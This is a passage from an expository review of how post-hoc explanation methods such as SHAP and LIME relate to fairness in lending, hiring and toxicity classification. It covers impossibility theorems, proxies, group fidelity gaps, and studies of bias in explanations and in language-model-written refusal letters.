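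One remedy is to give people more information along with the explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that SHAP values become informative if they come with a guarantee that they differ by no more than a sufficiently small amount between similar people. A lender could state that the contribution of job tenure varies by no more than 0.02 among applicants with similar forms. It would first have to establish that this limit holds, since SHAP values can be stable only if the model is. Even then, a plot of contributions against job tenure could mislead if the effect of tenure depends on other inputs.

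*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proposes replacing the rule SHAP uses to value each set of known inputs, and argues that the corrected scores are safe to use and come with strong guarantees. Letters based on this version might be more reliable, but the scores would measure something different from ordinary SHAP scores, so a reader would need to know which version the lender used.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

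Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They ask whether someone can use an attribution to answer a specific question about the model, such as whether a slightly higher value of one input would raise the score. Their main theorem makes two assumptions about the method:

- The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, such as the average score. Bilodeau and colleagues call this property "complete", but it does not mean that the explanation includes every important factor.
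- The method is linear, so the contributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate contributions.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any function in a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet.

"No better than guessing" refers here to the sum of two rates: how often someone is right when the score would rise, and how often they are right when it would not. Someone who ignores the explanation and answers "yes, the score would rise" at random 70% of the time will score 70% on the first and 30% on the second, for a total of 100%. Any other rate of random guessing gives the same total. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for some questions about the model's behaviour near the applicant, no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher one.

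The model that uses only job tenure shows why. If the average score is 0.50 and an applicant with 4 years scores 0.60, tenure must contribute +0.10 because it is the only input. Two such models could give different scores to someone with 5 years, such as 0.65 and 0.55, and tenure would still contribute +0.10 for the applicant with 4 years in both. That applicant might take the positive number to mean that more time in the job would help, but in the second model a fifth year would lower the score.

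The theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they usually do. For example, a reader who knows that the model is linear can recover the exact weight by dividing the contribution by the distance from the average. But Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have also seen explanation methods fail in many practical cases.

They recommend choosing the question first, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. They prove that this works for sufficiently smooth models, given enough runs. In the example, the lender could change 4 years to 5 and look at the new score. An applicant with only a letter cannot run the model, so the recommendation helps lenders and auditors more than the people they assess.

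Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reply that the test is unfair to SHAP because the questions concern a whole neighbourhood around the applicant, whereas one SHAP value describes a single point. Someone who had the contribution for every possible job tenure could plot the curve and see whether it rises or falls after 4 years. They are right, and this is a good reason for auditors to look at many explanations, but it does not help an applicant who receives only one. Even many separate points do not determine what happens between them unless there is some limit on how quickly the curve can change.

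Enouen and Liu think SHAP's real weakness is its handling of inputs that matter only in combination. Tests that change one input at a time cannot detect these effects. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also focuses on groups of inputs, and argues that attributions to individual inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while attributions to whole groups can succeed. In the earlier case where a short credit history and heavy use of credit together added 4 points of risk, a grouped explanation would assign all 4 points to the pair, so the applicant would know to check both entries.

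A different theorem concerns inputs that carry nearly the same information. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, here meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. If one model relies on income and an equally accurate one relies on taxes paid, a faithful ranking has to change with the model. Calling the two inputs tied would avoid the conflict, but the ranking would no longer be complete. The paper also says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". That is a misreading, because SHAP has both properties. Their theorem is about what people can infer from methods that have both.

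In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar, who writes about interpretable machine learning, objects to abandoning imperfect methods, an attitude he calls "explainability perfectionism". He accepts the criticisms mainly as guidance for research. Günther and colleagues agree that explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding errors in code. For example, one explanation revealed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", which a developer could confirm by checking the training data. A refused applicant usually has no way to check, so a lender has less excuse for giving them an unreliable explanation.

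### Whether explanations can certify fair reasoning

Popoola and Sheppard make the stronger claim that post-hoc methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs are "structurally incapable" of certifying a fair decision process. In their view, better algorithms cannot change this. They define fairness for explanations rather than decisions, under which every protected group should receive the same mix of explanations among people who are alike in all features relevant to the task.

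The claim rests on a proposition, with a sketched proof, that one model can satisfy the definition and another can violate it even when a post-hoc method gives both the same distribution of explanations. But the definition applies to the explanations themselves. If every applicant gets the same explanation from both models, either both models satisfy the definition or neither does.

The proposition could be true in a weaker sense, if only the overall mix of explanations has to match. Suppose 100 women and 100 men are alike in every relevant respect, and two models each produce 100 letters about income and 100 about debt. The first model sends 50 of each to the women and 50 of each to the men, while the second sends all the debt letters to the women and all the income letters to the men. The overall mix is the same, but only the first model satisfies the definition. An auditor could still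 tell the models apart by sorting the letters by sex, so this weaker version of the proposition does not show that certification is impossible.

The survey also attributes more to some earlier papers than they contain:

- According to Popoola and Sheppard, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that no post-hoc method based on axioms can reliably distinguish fair from unfair models. The actual theorem is narrower. It covers three particular attribution methods and shows that two classifiers can agree on all realistic data but have very different explanations. It also assumes that realistic data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Anders and colleagues go on to propose modified explanations that are significantly more robust.
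- Popoola and Sheppard cite Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing the Unwashable*, as further evidence that methods based on outputs cannot certify fairness. Shamsabadi and colleagues do prove that misleading explanations are difficult to avoid, but they also present a working detector. It compares how often a simple explanatory model agrees with the original in different groups. The differences were much larger for deliberately misleading explanations than for honest ones.
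- The survey credits Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, with documenting worse explanations for minorities. Their experiments measure something else, namely how much each input contributes to a model's accuracy and to the gap between groups. They do say that existing explanation tools do not reliably show whether a model is fair, which supports the survey's general concern.

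A method that uses a limited number of outputs cannot rule out different behaviour elsewhere unless the auditor knows something more about the model. The owner of a discriminatory model can obtain harmless-looking explanations of it. Such explanations therefore do not prove that a model is fair. They also do not provide the "lower bound" on fairness that Popoola and Sheppard say auditors receive, because a profoundly unfair model could produce them too.

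An auditor can establish some facts about a model from its inputs and outputs alone. If an application consists of twenty yes/no answers, there are only 1,048,576 possible applications, and a computer can score them all. If one of the answers is the applicant's sex, the auditor can then determine with certainty whether changing it ever changes the score. For longer forms, the auditor can use a random sample. If switching the recorded sex changes none of the scores of 3,000 randomly chosen applicants, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change the score of fewer than one applicant in a thousand.

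Both checks require evidence, from records or inspections, that the lender actually uses the model the auditor tested. With either check, the auditor must still judge which inputs are relevant to the task, and would have to even if they knew every score the model would give. Popoola and Sheppard's definition permits explanations to differ between people from different neighbourhoods if neighbourhood is relevant, but the same explanations may violate the definition if neighbourhood is merely a proxy for race.

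## Why an explanation that gives race or sex no weight does not show fairness

An auditor who finds that the explanations of a lender's model give sex no weight cannot conclude that the model is fair to women. The model can still treat women worse through proxies for sex. Taking sex into account may even lead a model to treat women and men more equally. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) therefore points out that a low weight on a protected attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness between groups. Some of the 175 articles it reviewed treat a low weight as a guarantee of equal selection rates.

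### Proxies after the attribute is gone

A model that never receives the applicant's group cannot respond to it, so interventional SHAP gives group a contribution of zero for every applicant. The lender could predict this zero before training the model, and it would be zero whether the two groups' scores were identical or far apart.

Suppose that the lender uses this formula, in which both measures run from 0 to 1:

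score = 2 × income measure + 1 × neighbourhood measure + 0 × group.

| | Weight | Average in A | Average in B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income measure | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Neighbourhood measure | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Group | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Score | – | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The average score is 0.8 lower in B. Half of the gap comes from income, half from neighbourhood and none from group. A refused applicant from B could receive an accurate letter that lists income and neighbourhood as the reasons and states that group played no part.

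An experiment by Begley and colleagues shows that a model's predictions may change little when it stops using a protected attribute. They trained a model on US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it with a penalty for responding to sex. This eliminated the model's dependence on sex, but the old and new models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people. The gap between women and men in the rate of positive predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. Two other inputs, marital status and relationship (which has values such as "husband" and "wife"), contributed more to the gap than before.

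The lender could remove the proxies too, but it would first have to decide which inputs count. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition of a proxy "far from obvious" and gives postcode, income and prior arrests as examples of variables that correlate strongly with race. A lender that dropped all such variables would have little left to predict with. It might also miss some, since even pymetrics' games, which use no demographic inputs, led to adverse impact in some positions.

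### Dividing a gap among the inputs

Explanations are better at locating a known disparity than at ruling one out. For each applicant, the SHAP contributions add up to the difference between that person's score and the overall average. If an auditor averages this sum over everyone in A, does the same for B and subtracts, the overall average cancels out:

average score in A − average score in B = Σ (average φᵢ in A − average φᵢ in B).

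The sum includes every input, so the inputs together account for the entire gap in the groups' average scores, even if group membership is not one of them. A developer can change how much of the gap is attributed to each input, as the penalty on sex did, but cannot shrink the total without bringing the groups' average scores closer together.

This works only if the explanations compare everyone with the same baseline. If the lender compared women with the average woman and men with the average man, the contributions would add up to zero on average for both sexes. The explanations would no longer show the gap, even though the scores would be the same.

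*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) applies the same idea to other measures, dividing gaps in selection rates or error rates among the inputs. It also calculates each input's effect within each group, which helps to show who would gain from a change. Suppose a high income raises acceptance rates for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing the role of income would narrow the gap by lowering acceptance for both. If marital status raises men's acceptance rate and lowers women's, reducing its role would help women. These are first guesses, because a retrained model may shift weight to other inputs.

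The share of the gap attributed to each input depends on the method. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) uses thought experiments to compare methods that intervene on inputs with methods that use statistical associations, and finds that each suits different cases. In the lender's example, conditional SHAP would attribute part of the 0.8 to the group input, because knowing someone's group helps predict their score.

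Real studies also disagree about what contributes to a disparity. Begley and colleagues found that marital status was a major contributor to the gap between women and men in the census data. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues used the same dataset with a different model and different ways of dividing the gap. In most of their results, age and working hours counted against women, but marital status counted against men. Someone looking for the source of the disparity could start with different features depending on which analysis they read.

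Dividing a gap by input also ignores how the inputs affect each other, as *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out. If living far from good jobs lowers people's incomes, some of the 0.4 that the lender's formula attributes to income comes from the neighbourhood. One alternative is to divide the gap among causal paths, such as group to neighbourhood to income to score, but this requires knowing the paths. For example, the software presented in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Fariha and colleagues, 2025) searches data for the causes of group differences, but it has to be given a causal diagram.

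### What the division leaves open

In the lender's example, income and neighbourhood contribute 0.4 each. Many people would accept income as a reason for a lower score but object to neighbourhood, and the numbers do not reflect that difference.

The SHAP software tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* tests what such a breakdown can detect. It simulates 10,000 loan applicants, about half of them women, whose true risk of default does not depend on sex. It then introduces errors one at a time into the records and trains a new model on each version.

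| Error in the records | Gap in average predicted risk | Inputs that account for it |
|---|---|---|
| Women's incomes are under-reported | Women look riskier | Reported income |
| Women's late payments are under-reported | Women look safer | Late payments |
| Women's defaults are under-reported | None | None |
| The same, and the model also receives a shopping score that correlates with sex | Women look safer | Shopping score |
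| The same, and women's job histories are also under-reported | None measurable | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |

In the first two cases, the breakdown points to the faulty input. But the tutorial notes that the breakdown would look the same if women really earned less, so someone would have to check the incomes against payslips to find out whether the records were wrong. If they were, correcting them would fix the problem, but a real difference in income would require a decision about how to treat it.

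In the third and fourth cases the target is faulty, as it was in the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. When no input correlates with sex, the model cannot reproduce the error in women's default records, so neither the scores nor the explanations show it. Once the model has the shopping score, the explanations attribute the gap between men's and women's scores to that input, and an auditor might waste time checking the shopping data, which are accurate.

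The SHAP tutorial suggests separating the two kinds of error by giving the model sex as an input, for diagnosis only. In the simulation, this moved the shopping score's entire contribution to sex, while job history's contribution stayed the same. This suggests that the shopping score's contribution came from errors in the default records, and job history's from errors in the job records. The method worked cleanly because the simulation had few inputs and a simple structure.

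Some lawyers and economists have considered a similar method for actual decisions. The lender includes race or sex when training the model, so that the model is less likely to use other inputs as proxies for it, and then enters the same value for every applicant. In *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, Gillis (2024) found that differences between the trained models led to meaningful differences in outcomes and disparities. When many inputs are correlated, the model's selection among them can be unstable, so the effect of the protected attribute does not separate cleanly from the effects of the other inputs. Gillis urges caution about relying on scrutiny of inputs in discrimination law.

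*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* is more optimistic about judging inputs and proposes a statistical test, based on US employment law, for whether an input systematically penalises otherwise qualified members of a protected group. To apply it, the lender could compare people in A and B who are equally likely to repay. If those in B still have much lower neighbourhood measures, the input penalises them for something other than their risk. This test is a better basis for rejecting an input than the input's contribution to a gap, but it requires trustworthy repayment records as well as explanations.

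Average contributions also don't determine how many people the lender approves or how often it makes mistakes. Suppose that income and neighbourhood can each earn an applicant one point, and that the lender approves only people who get both points. In both group A and group B, half the people get the income point and half get the neighbourhood point. In A, the same people get both points, so the lender approves half the group. In B, everyone gets exactly one point, so the lender approves no one.

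Each input then contributes +0.5 for half the people in each group and −0.5 for the other half. The average score is 1 in both groups, and the breakdown shows no disparity. But the lender approves half of A and nobody in B. Suppose half of each group would repay, and in A the people who would repay are those with both points. The false negative rate is then 0% in A and 100% in B.

The example illustrates half of a lemma in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which is that scores can be distributed differently in two groups even if every input's contributions have the same distribution in both. The other half is that scores can have the same distribution in both groups even if the contributions do not, because differences in the contributions can cancel out.

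One remedy is to compare the two groups' whole score distributions. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) does this by measuring how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's. In the example, that distance is 1 point, half from scores moving up and half from scores moving down. This would show that the groups' scores differ, but not how their error rates compare.

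### The case for using explanations

In the last row of the simulation, the explanation revealed two errors that did not show up in a comparison of average scores because they cancelled out. Women with low shopping scores still got worse credit scores than they should have, because errors in their job histories counted against them and nothing made up for it. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) also makes the general point that a model can have equal outcomes across groups while treating them differently.

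Popoola and Sheppard give the example of two approved applicants who differ only in their group. The model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Selection rates would not reveal this difference, but accurate explanations could. The difference might affect the applicants later, for instance if one takes on more debt.

Deck and colleagues sort the benefits that researchers claim for explanations into seven types, and their criticisms help show which claims have support. The vaguest claim, that explanations help to achieve fairness, has the least support, because people can compare selection rates and error rates without any explanation, and a fully understandable model can still be unfair. There is more support for the narrower claim that explanations can help people check whether a model relies on illegitimate inputs, where they already agree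 which inputs are legitimate.

Claims that explanations can find the source of a disparity also have some support from the simulation, but they depend on assumptions about what counts as unfair. Deck and colleagues add that a fair procedure involves more than leaving out certain inputs. They cite six requirements from research on organisations, including accuracy, consistency and a way to correct mistakes. An explanation may help reveal bias, but it does not give people a way to appeal a decision.

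Developers can also use explanations to change a model or its data. *FairSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values to find the records and inputs that contribute most to unfairness, then modifies them before training. It reports larger fairness gains than existing methods, with little change to the data. Deck and colleagues warn that methods like this can make matters worse if they remove patterns a model needs to predict well for a smaller group.

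### A test on hate speech detectors

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured how well explanations work for three of these purposes: finding biased predictions, choosing the fairest model and reducing bias in training. They tested five language models that label online comments as toxic or not. They trained BERT and RoBERTa for the task and gave written instructions to Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The comments came from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw datasets, and each mentioned a race, gender or religion. Wang and colleagues excluded comments with slurs, because a slur is a reasonable sign of toxicity.

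To measure bias in a single prediction, the researchers replaced the words for one group with words for another and recorded how much the model's confidence changed. If a model is 80% sure that a comment about Black people is toxic, and 72% sure after "Black" becomes "white", the individual unfairness is 8 points. They then explained the original prediction with 16 variants of common attribution methods and checked how much weight each gave to the group words.

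The best methods gave these words more weight when the prediction was more biased. The table shows the correlations for race in Civil Comments, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion hides a word and records how the prediction changes. The model's attention weights control how it combines information from different words. These models represent each word as many numbers, each with its own gradient. One gradient variant averages these gradients, so positive and negative values can cancel out. The other avoids this by measuring their overall size.

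Even a correlation of 0.32 can help pick out predictions to examine. When Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the highest gradient size for the group words, the average unfairness was 5.02 points among the flagged predictions and 0.09 among the rest. Asking a language model to judge whether the predictions were biased worked less well.

The success is partly due to the test's design. Occlusion measures the effect of removing a group word, and individual unfairness measures the effect of replacing it with another, so the two should often agree. Anyone who can list the group words can also swap them and measure the bias directly. The list doesn't have to be complete, though, since explanations detected gender bias almost as well when Wang and colleagues checked only five pronouns instead of 222 words for each gender.

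A bigger limitation is that the test covers only bias that depends on explicit group words. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found hate speech detectors to be biased against African-American English. A comment in that dialect may contain no word for a race, so checking the weight on such words would not reveal the bias. The dialect acts as a proxy for race, like the neighbourhood in the lender's formula.

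Standard tests of faithfulness did not help identify the best methods either. On BERT, occlusion without the sign was best at finding racial bias but had the second-lowest score of 15 methods on comprehensiveness, one of these tests. The tests cover all the words in a comment, whereas finding racial bias depends on only a few.

Wang and colleagues found that explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest model. They compared seven versions of each smaller model and four of each larger one, most of which used a technique to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by the average weight explanations gave to group words in a sample of 200 or 500 comments, then by individual unfairness on a separate test set. No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness on the first sample. That measurement ranked the versions of the larger models perfectly and often took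 less computation. A technique that reduces bias can also change how a model distributes weight among words, which may be why weights are comparable within one model but not between models.

Neither the explanations nor the unfairness measured in the first sample predicted better than chance how the models ranked on gaps between groups in accuracy or error rates. An auditor who wants to compare models on these gaps therefore needs a larger sample with correct labels.

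The third use, training, had better results. Wang and colleagues penalized the model for relying on group words, much as Begley and colleagues did for sex, but they chose the penalty's strength by testing both fairness and accuracy. This consistently reduced gaps in the false negative rate, the share of toxic comments that the model misses. With a penalty based on integrated gradients, for example, BERT's gap between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.85 to 2.14 points on average over three runs, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gaps in accuracy and false positive rates grew by around two points, even in versions tuned to reduce them.

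Training a model against an explanation method can also make that method less useful for detecting bias. After training that penalised attention to group words, attention became much worse at revealing the remaining bias. Occlusion still worked well, so it is safer to check a model with a different method from the one used in training.

### When using a protected attribute is fairer

One of the other techniques in the study, counterfactual data augmentation, teaches a model to ignore group words by adding copies of the training comments with those words swapped. These are the results for BERT and race in Civil Comments:

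| | Ordinary training | With swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.38% | 76.83% |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.17 points | 0.50 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.50 points | 5.88 points |
| Gap in false negative rates | 10.04 points | 18.45 points |

The model became much less sensitive to whether a comment mentioned Black or white people, but the gap between the two groups in how often it missed toxic comments about them nearly doubled. Someone who checked only how the model responded to group words would have recorded a large improvement.

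Wang and colleagues did not establish why this happened, but Deck and colleagues describe a possible cause. The language of hate speech differs by target group, so the same phrase may be harmless in a comment about one group and abusive in a comment about another. A model that cannot take the group into account has to treat the phrase the same way in both comments.

Deck and colleagues give a similar example involving university admissions tests. Some applicants can afford coaching and repeated attempts, so their scores may overstate their ability compared with applicants who cannot. If the share who can afford these differs by group, a model that knows each applicant's group can interpret the scores more accurately. The COMPAS figures suggest another example, since a high-risk rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. A model that took sex into account could correct this, and a faithful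 explanation of that model would give sex a non-zero weight.

Deck and colleagues cite the argument that ignoring group membership makes sense as a standard of fairness only if differences between groups result from personal choices. If the differences result partly from past discrimination, treating identical forms the same way can continue the effects of that discrimination.

Giving weight to a protected attribute can also offset the effects of proxies. Begley and colleagues corrected their census model by training an adjustment to its predictions. In the corrected model, sex and relationship almost perfectly offset the effects of marital status and the other inputs on the gap. The lender could do something similar by adding 0.4 to the score of everyone in B. The contributions to the gap would then be 0.4 from income, 0.4 from neighbourhood and −0.4 from group, and the gap would fall from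 0.8 to 0.4. An auditor who objected to any weight on group would reject this formula and accept the original one, even though its gap is twice as large.

The sign of the contribution helps distinguish this adjustment from direct discrimination. If the lender instead deducted 0.4 from everyone in B, group membership would contribute +0.4 to the gap, increasing it to 1.2. But a negative sign does not prove that an adjustment is justified. If neighbourhood predicts repayment equally well in both groups and the lender adds 0.4 in B, applicants in B will be a higher risk than applicants with the same score in the other group.

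US credit rules forbid such an adjustment for race or sex, so if a faithful explanation of a US lender's model gives sex a non-zero weight, that is a sign of a legal problem, whichever group the weight helps.

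## When explanations are less accurate or less useful for some groups

An auditor who uses explanations to compare groups relies on the explanations being equally accurate for each group, but often they are not. An explanation method can describe a model's decisions well for most applicants and badly for a minority. Even when two applicants receive letters with equally accurate advice, one may find the advice much harder to follow.

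### Fidelity within each group

One way to explain a complex model is to train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of people for whom it gives the same decision as the complex model. High fidelity does not mean the decisions are correct, because fidelity compares the surrogate's decisions with the complex model's, not with what borrowers later did.

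Suppose the lender's model refuses people with permanent jobs if they ask for a loan longer than 36 months, and seasonal workers if they ask for one longer than 24. Everyone in group A has a permanent job, and everyone in group B does seasonal work. In both groups, 60% of applicants ask for up to 24 months, 20% for 25 to 36 months and 20% for longer. The surrogate can have only one cut-off.

| | Group A (9,000) | Group B (1,000) | All |
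|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity with a cut-off of 36 months | 100% | 80% | 98% |
| Fidelity with a cut-off of 24 months | 80% | 100% | 82% |

Training gives the explanation a 36-month limit because that limit matches the model's decisions for more people. Ordinary training can neglect a small group in the same way. If a seasonal worker asks for a 48-month loan, the lender refuses and explains that its limit is 36 months. The applicant then asks for 36 months and is refused again, because the explanation does not match how the model treats seasonal workers.

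Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define two measures of this unevenness. Write F for overall fidelity and Fⱼ for fidelity in group j. The maximum gap from the average is

Δ = max over j of (F − Fⱼ),

which is 98 − 80, or 18 points, in the example. The mean gap between groups averages the difference in fidelity over every pair of groups. Here there is only one pair, so it is 20 points. The gap from the average depends on group sizes. If A and B were equally large, overall fidelity would be 90% and the gap only 10 points, although the explanations would be just as bad for B.

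Uneven fidelity can also hide a disparity. The lender's model approves 80% of A and 60% of B, an impact ratio of 0.75, but the surrogate predicts approval for 80% of both. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates the gap in selection rates by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, where a wrongly predicted approval counts as +1 and a wrongly predicted refusal as −1. The average error here is 0 in A and +0.2 in B, which accounts for the missing 20 points. If the surrogate had wrongly predicted as many refusals as approvals in B, it would have shown the right selection rates despite its low fidelity.

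### Gaps in four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues measured these gaps for two kinds of model, a neural network and a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight. Neither received the protected attribute. The researchers explained single decisions with LIME and SHAP. They also imitated each whole model with a small decision tree and with a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. These are the maximum gaps from the average for the neural networks, in percentage points:

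| Prediction | Groups | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

For logistic regression, no gap exceeded 3.7 points, probably because simple surrogates can approximate a simple model well. The large gaps for law students arose partly because the researchers repeated the records of students who failed in the training data, to compensate for a pass rate of about 95%. Without this step, LIME's mean gap between racial groups was 2.9 points instead of 12.2.

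SHAP had no fidelity gap between groups in any dataset because its contributions always add up to the model's own score. By this measure its fidelity is perfect for everyone, even though the individual contributions can be misleading. Gaps appeared when the researchers let SHAP use only some of the inputs, as a refusal letter does when it lists four reasons. LIME's gaps also tended to grow with fewer inputs.

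Zewe (2022) reports in *In bias we trust?*, a news article from the researchers' university, that explanations are often significantly lower in quality for minoritized subgroups. The study's own results are more mixed. In 16 comparisons using trees and GAMs, fidelity was lowest for the minority group six times and for the majority seven times. LIME's explanations of the income network were also worse for men, the majority in that dataset. With two groups, the worse-served group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the data. For LIME, the gap from the average was 6.9 points and the gap between the groups was 20.6, so the better-served group made up about a third of the data, which is consistent with that group being women. Neglect of small groups therefore cannot be the only cause of these differences.

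To reduce the gaps, the researchers trained LIME's formulas twice, giving extra weight the second time to cases the first attempt got wrong. The gaps shrank for three of the four neural networks, but some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Training the tree on equal numbers from each group did not help consistently, and it substantially widened one gap in the intensive care data.

Changing the underlying model had more effect. When the researchers trained the law school network to have more equal selection rates, the tree's mean gap between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But when they pushed the selection rates close to equality, the network predicted that over 99% of students would pass, which made it easy to imitate for every group but not very useful.

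To estimate the harm from unequal fidelity, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction and an explanation. They calculated that it could cause over 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year, or about a third of a percentage point. The simulation makes these assumptions about how often the officer decides correctly:

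| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| The model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

Poor explanations help in the bottom row because they may alert the officer to a mistake. Suppose the model is right nine times out of ten, and explanations are good for everyone in one group but only 70% of the other. By these figures, the accuracy of the officer's decisions would differ by 0.7 points between the groups. The figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged beer reviews, and the researchers chose the other two because they seemed reasonable, so the true effect on admissions could be larger or smaller.

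### What causes the gaps

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 people in two groups and changed one property of the data at a time to look for causes of these disparities. They tested only one explanation method, LIME. The largest gaps between the groups all occurred with neural networks.

| Property of the data | Example for the lender | Largest gap between groups |
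|---|---|---|
| An input relates differently to the outcome in each group | Job tenure predicts repayment only in A | 27.6 points |
| Training records cover only part of one group's range | No records of people in B with low incomes | about 4.5 points |
| Few training records from one group | B makes up 5% of past borrowers | 1.6 points |
| A relevant input is missing | The form does not ask about savings | 1.6 points |

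Differences in the groups' patterns therefore affected the gap much more than differences in their shares of the training records. For models that did not receive people's group as an input, raising the disadvantaged group's share from 5% to 50% hardly changed the gap. Collecting more records from B may improve the lender's model without making its explanations more equal.

When the patterns differed, the gap was larger for networks that were not given people's group as an input. Such a network may have to infer the group from other inputs, which can make its scores change in ways that LIME's linear formula cannot capture. A lender that is not allowed to use race or sex could easily have this problem.

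Linear models had small fidelity gaps between groups even when the groups' patterns differed, because the models were too simple to learn the difference. Equal fidelity is therefore a poor reason to choose a model, since LIME can describe a model equally well for both groups even when the model treats one group as if it were the other.

Mhasawade and colleagues also tested the income dataset, where some results were the opposite of those in the simulation. For example, leaving out a relevant input increased the gap in the simulation, but leaving out nationality slightly reduced it in the income data. The simulation identifies possible causes, but it does not reliably predict whether a gap will grow or shrink in real data.

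### Explanations of language classifiers

Some studies have looked for similar gaps in text classifiers. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, applied six feature attribution methods to five language models, all tiny by current standards. They measured how faithful the explanations were, how many words they involved, and how much they changed when the input changed slightly.

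Dhaini and colleagues compared explanations of texts about women and men across 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method, measure and training run. The explanations differed significantly in 72.4% of combinations, while chance would produce about 5%. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper calls a difference of that size considerable, but by the usual convention it is small. Which gender had the more faithful explanations often depended more on the model than on the explanation method.

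In two of the four datasets, the task was to identify the gender in a sentence. The sentences came in pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Dhaini and colleagues trained two models from scratch on these balanced pairs, and more than 80% of the comparisons still showed a significant difference. They conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparity.

Another possible reason is that a model could solve this task by looking for female words and answering "male" when it finds none. Removing "she" would then change its answer, but no word in a sentence about a man would have the same effect. The explanations for the two sentences would therefore differ even if both were perfectly faithful.

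The most realistic dataset was a text version of the COMPAS records, in which gender was only one of several facts about each defendant. On the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests, 63% of runs showed a significant difference between women and men. But these records were not matched pairs, so the women and men also differed in other ways, such as their number of past offences.

Developers can train a model to reduce some of these gaps. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) describes training a text classifier to suppress demographic information and to match the reasons people give for a label. The training made the explanations more plausible and reduced the differences in plausibility between groups, but this does not show that the explanations were equally faithful.

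### Letters that language models write from SHAP values

Even if the SHAP values are equally accurate for everyone, a language model can introduce differences when it turns the values into a letter. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested this with five language models. Each model wrote letters to 100 people from each of four datasets: refused borrowers, employees denied a promotion, students assigned to remedial classes and rejected law school applicants. The letters had to explain the three inputs with the largest SHAP contributions in no more than 250 words.

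The researchers generated the letters under three conditions, in which they disclosed the person's protected attributes to the language model, withheld them, or changed one of them and kept everything else the same. When they disclosed an attribute, they also told the model that the decision had not depended on it. Comparing the letters in five ways helps separate the causes of a disparity.

| Letters compared | What a difference indicates |
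|---|---|
| Two groups, attributes disclosed | The letters differ for some reason |
| Two groups, attributes withheld | Other facts about the people affect the letters |
| The same group, disclosed and withheld | Disclosing the attributes affects the letters |
| The same person, true and swapped attribute | The value of the attribute affects the letters |
| People from different groups, shown with the same attributes | Other facts matter even when the attributes look the same |

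The researchers used another language model to extract the claims from each letter, then compared the claims with the SHAP values. The model extracted everything correctly from 94 of 100 letters checked by hand. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found 19 significant disparities in faithfulness, 34 in the facts mentioned, and 6 in tone.

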